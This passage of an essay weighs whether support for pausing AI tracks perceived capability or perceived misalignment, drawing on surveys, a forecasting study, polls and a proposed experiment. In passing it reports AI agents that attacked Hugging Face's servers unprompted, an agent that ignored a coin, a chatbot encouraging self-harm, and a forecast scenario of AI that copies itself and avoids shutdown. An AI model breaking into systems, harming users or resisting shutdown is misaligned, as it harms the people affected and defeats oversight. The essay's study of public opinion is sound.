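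The weights are invented, and the result depends on them. Without the 0.3c term, doubling either belief would have the same effect. People may also worry about misbehaviour even when the system is weak, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm. If 0.5m is added to the original formula to account for this, concern starts at 0.21. Doubling m raises it to 0.39, while doubling c raises it to only 0.27.

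### Why power could count against a pause

AI that seems more powerful also seems more useful, and the reward for building it first looks larger, so greater perceived capability could reduce support for a pause. Subtracting 0.5c from the original formula to account for these expected benefits gives support of c(m − 0.2).

Raising c from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts support from 0.01 to 0.05 for someone with m at 0.3, but lowers it from −0.01 to −0.05 for someone with m at 0.1. News of more powerful AI would therefore widen the gap in support between these two people, and whether each person's support rose or fell would depend on how much misalignment they perceived.

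Officials and company leaders are the most likely to become more opposed to a pause, because they have the most to gain from winning the race. In the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, a bigger prize makes competitors tolerate more risk. Most voters don't expect to win anything, so a breakthrough could make the public more cautious and governments less so.

Governments don't always respond to capability by speeding up. In June, the White House temporarily banned two Anthropic models because it feared misuse rather than misalignment.

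A survey that tests both predictions has to ask about benefits and risks separately, because a person may see AI as both highly beneficial and highly risky. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of support for military AI, asks four questions about each for this reason. A survey about a pause could do the same. A single question about whether AI is good or bad would not identify people who are both impressed by AI and frightened of it.

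### What existing surveys can show

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that separately changes how capable and how misaligned people believe AI is, then measures their support for a pause. The nearest large experiments vary the policy instead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to choose between packages of AI rules. Respondents generally put safety ahead of innovation and preferred international rules to national ones. But the paper says "we know surprisingly little" about how people's views of AI's risks shape the rules they want.

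The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 survey comes closer, because it asked about AI at two levels of capability. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, gives the results for "expert-level" AI, which can be set beside those for superhuman AI:

| AI described | Should never be developed | Not until proven safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level | 17% | 40% | 57% |
| Superhuman | 30% | About 34% | 64% |

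Total opposition is only 7 percentage points higher for superhuman AI, but the share who would never allow it is nearly twice as large. This is probably the best available evidence that support for a pause follows perceived capability. It is confounded, though, because people may also expect superhuman AI to be harder to control.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offers some evidence that concern about AI doesn't follow perceived capability. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI performed worse than people fell by 7 percentage points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Over the same period, the share who said AI does more harm than good barely changed, going from 40 to 39 per cent. However, the changes in perceived capability were small, and thinking AI is harmful isn't the same as wanting a pause.

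The same Gallup survey suggests that AI's current performance is a poor measure of what worries people. Americans on the whole rated AI below people at every task compared, yet 79 per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. They expect either that AI will improve a great deal or that employers will use it even where it does worse work.

A question about the future would capture more of how capable people think AI is. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked Swedes what they expected AI to do and by when, and found that the public thought transformative developments unlikely. The paper raises the possibility that this could lead a country to spend too little on long-term safety. That would fit the capability hypothesis, with people worrying less because they expect little from AI. This is still a guess, and only a quarter of the people invited took part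 in the survey.

### Fear of harm and support for bans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what predicts support for slowing AI. The researchers used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to measure support, on a scale from 1 to 7, for slowing AI and for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. They measured perceived risk as the average response to four statements: that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm the respondent, other Americans and future generations.

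People who saw more risk were much more supportive of slowing AI and of bans. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk (about 1.6 points) went with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations (about 0.8 points) in support for slowing AI and 0.59 standard deviations (about 1.0 point) in support for bans. Demographics explained 6–8 per cent of the variation in support. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised this to 20–28 per cent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 per cent.

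The four statements don't distinguish fear of powerful AI from fear of disobedient AI. Someone who expects to lose a job to an obedient system could agree that AI may be personally harmful. But the average answers suggest that many people don't need to expect extinction to support a ban. Agreement with the statement about extinction averaged 3.9, just below the neutral point of 4, while support for banning AI smarter than humans averaged 4.7. People may want to ban something that has only a modest chance of killing everyone.

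Two other results bear on the hypothesis indirectly:

- **Control.** The measure of trust in AI companies included a question about whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions, which is close to asking about misalignment. People with more of this trust were less keen on slowing AI. Once perceived risk was in the analysis, such trust no longer predicted opposition to bans. The measure also covered general trust and whether companies put safety over profits, so the result may say little about control.
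- **Familiarity.** People who more often used AI or came across news about it were less likely to want it slowed. If frequent users are also more impressed by AI, this counts against the capability hypothesis. But they trusted AI more as well, and people who like a technology tend to use it more.

National trends don't match that second result. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to research topics by March 2026, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of Gallup respondents who said AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent. Use and hostility can therefore rise together in a country, even if the heaviest users are the least hostile.

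*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) also links fear that AI may become uncontrollable with the view that current rules are too weak. An uncontrollable system has to be both powerful and disobedient, so the question doesn't separate perceived capability from perceived misalignment. A bigger problem is that all these surveys measured opinions at a single point in time. They can't rule out that a general dislike of AI leads people to agree that it is dangerous, untrustworthy and in need of a ban, without any of those opinions causing the others.

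### Can arguments change people's estimates?

Questioning the same people before and after they learn something gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used this method at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

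Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
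|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI is dangerous may feel some pressure to agree. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. The audience was far from typical, since AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question in 2023.

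Neither survey asked about a pause or about how powerful people thought AI would become. Soares's argument depends on AI being both powerful and misaligned, so we can't tell from the result which belief persuaded people. But before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. This included most of those who put the risk below 40 per cent, so people evidently don't need to think a disaster is likely to want someone to act.

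### Sceptics and imagined disasters

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 forecasting study of what would change the minds of people who had thought hard about the subject. Eleven sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records, and eleven people concerned about AI held discussions over eight weeks. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent.

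The sceptics and the concerned group hardly disagreed about capability in general. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. So expecting very capable AI isn't enough to make someone fear a catastrophe. The groups did disagree about how soon AI would far exceed human ability, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

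Participants also estimated the risk assuming that certain events would happen by 2030. The table gives the median estimates. The forecasts for the mathematics problem and the single disaster took ten minutes, and those for the other two events took longer.

| Imagined event | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 24% |
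| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 0.25% | 0.10% | 32% | 22% |
| Two AI disasters, the second much larger | 1.3% | 0.10% | 17% | 23% |
| Evaluators find AI able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1.0% | 0.10% | 25% | 23% |

Even two disasters, the second with perhaps 100,000 deaths, left the median sceptic at 1.3 per cent. That is a very small change in percentage points, but it is thirteen times the original estimate. (In a ten-minute version of the same question, the sceptics went only to 0.32 per cent.)

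Of the items in the table, the mathematics problem comes closest to demonstrating pure capability, and it moved the sceptics least. OpenAI later published a solution to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The sceptics responded much more to evidence of AI that was both powerful and hard to stop, which fits the illustration's cm term better than its 0.3c term.

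These medians come from tiny groups, and they concern the risk of catastrophe rather than policy. A low estimate doesn't imply opposition to a pause. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 per cent chance.

### Do warning shots change policy?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could change policy. Many people in AI safety have hoped that one would lead to the restraint that arguments haven't produced. Drug regulation is an encouraging precedent. In 1962, a stalled bill to tighten American drug laws passed within months of news that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad.

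The concerned forecasters may have expected something similar. They put the risk of catastrophe lower if two escalating disasters happened than if they didn't, which makes sense if governments would respond strongly. But given only ten minutes, they put it higher, at 37 per cent. A disaster is both a reason for governments to act and a sign that AI is more dangerous than people thought, and the forecasters don't seem to have settled which matters more.

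Policy attention can also grow without a disaster. Three of the concerned forecasters lowered their estimates during the study because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. This concern was a response to a more capable model. But Roussel and colleagues caution that greater concern doesn't necessarily change policy.

Doubters reply that an incident will lead to limits on AI development only if it comes early enough to act on, shocks people, is obviously caused by AI, and turns people against building more powerful AI. Supporters of limits must also have a policy ready to enact. The thalidomide scandal met the equivalent conditions, with a bill already before Congress.

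Many plausible AI disasters would fail at least one of them. If someone used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove it, since scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. Governments would probably also turn to AI for a vaccine. A cyberattack on fuel or electricity supplies would be easier to connect to AI, but the natural response would be to buy AI-based defences. And if incidents get worse gradually, people may get used to them. COVID-19 killed millions, and most countries have still done little to prepare for the next pandemic.

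The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met some of the conditions. AI was clearly responsible, and there was still time to act. But nobody was hurt, and most people have never used the platform. In August, OpenAI cited the attack when it slowed its own work for a few weeks. Washington responded with a voluntary accord that doesn't limit capabilities, and no law followed.

OpenAI's slowdown also shows how hard it is to separate the two beliefs in practice. The company was reacting both to the attack, which was evidence of misalignment, and to test results, which were evidence of capability.

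### Opinion before and after the July attack

In published polls, between 57 and 71 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast before the July 2026 attack, and between 50 and 64 per cent did afterwards. The polls don't show the rise in support for slowing AI that we would expect if warning shots change public opinion.

The pollsters' methods differ too much to compare their results directly, and even one pollster's results can vary. The 71 per cent comes from an Economist/YouGov poll reported in mid-May in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), but another YouGov poll within a few weeks of it found 65 per cent. A six-point change after the attack would therefore prove little.

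Opinion of AI was also getting worse before anyone had heard of the attack. In July, Gallup reported an eight-point rise in the share of people who see AI as more harmful than helpful. It almost certainly finished its interviews before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* notes that other surveys had found the same trend. Any rise in the autumn might just continue that trend.

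The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could support a better comparison. It reports two surveys with the same core questions, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. The second ended the day before OpenAI made the connection. A third would show whether opinion changed faster after the attack than before.

The other is the Rutgers survey, which ran from 5 July to 1 August. Its researchers could compare people who answered before 20 July with people who answered later. The two groups would have to be otherwise similar, and they may not be, because people who respond late to an online survey can differ from those who respond at once.

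Even with a perfect series of polls, it would be hard to isolate the attack's effect on support for a pause. AI systems became visibly more capable over the same months, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in early September. The heads of the leading companies endorsed slower development on 12 September, and Trump called the warnings a hoax on 14 September. AP-NORC began its interviews on 24 September, by which time some people will have been swayed by the executives and others by Trump.

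Even if nothing else had happened that summer, the attack would be a poor test of the capability hypothesis. It showed people both that AI agents could break into another company's servers and that they would do so without being asked, so a rise in support for a pause could have come from perceived capability or perceived misalignment.

### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate the beliefs, researchers would have to change one at a time. They could give each participant one of four short reports, chosen at random, and all four could be true:

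| | Behaves as intended | Misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited system** | A program that translates menus | The agent that ignored the coin |
| **Powerful system** | AI that solves a famous mathematics problem | The agents that attacked Hugging Face |

Everyone would then choose between a pause, mandatory safety standards and no new rules. This is better than a yes-or-no question because support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative.

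Suppose that 20 per cent choose a pause after reading about the translation program, 24 per cent after the coin agent, 32 per cent after the mathematics result and 44 per cent after the attack. Greater capability raises support by 12 points when the system shows no misalignment and by 20 points when it does, an average effect of 16 points. Misalignment raises support by 4 points when the system is limited and by 12 points when it is powerful, an average effect of 8 points. The effect of capability is therefore 8 points larger, which is also the gap between the mathematics result and the coin agent. The difference between the two effects always equals the gap in support between the powerful system that shows no misalignment and the limited one that does.

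The four groups could also produce other patterns. If support were high only after the attack, people would want a pause only if they believed AI was both capable and misaligned. If support were lower after the mathematics result than after the translation program, the opposite prediction, that impressive AI makes people less willing to pause, would be right.

The researchers would also have to ask participants how powerful and how controllable they thought AI was after reading a report. Reading about a brilliant system may also make people think it is harder to control, and a report about mathematics may change one belief more than a report about a coin changes the other. To compare the two beliefs fairly, the researchers would measure how much support changes for each point of change in belief. Using several reports of each kind would help, since people might react to hacking or mathematics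 for reasons unrelated to either belief.

To detect a gap of 5 percentage points reliably, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, which is affordable for a national survey.

Testing the prediction about governments and companies requires different participants, such as legislative staff, officials and executives, who are much harder to recruit. With 200 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points, so it could easily miss a modest hardening among the people who would decide on a pause.
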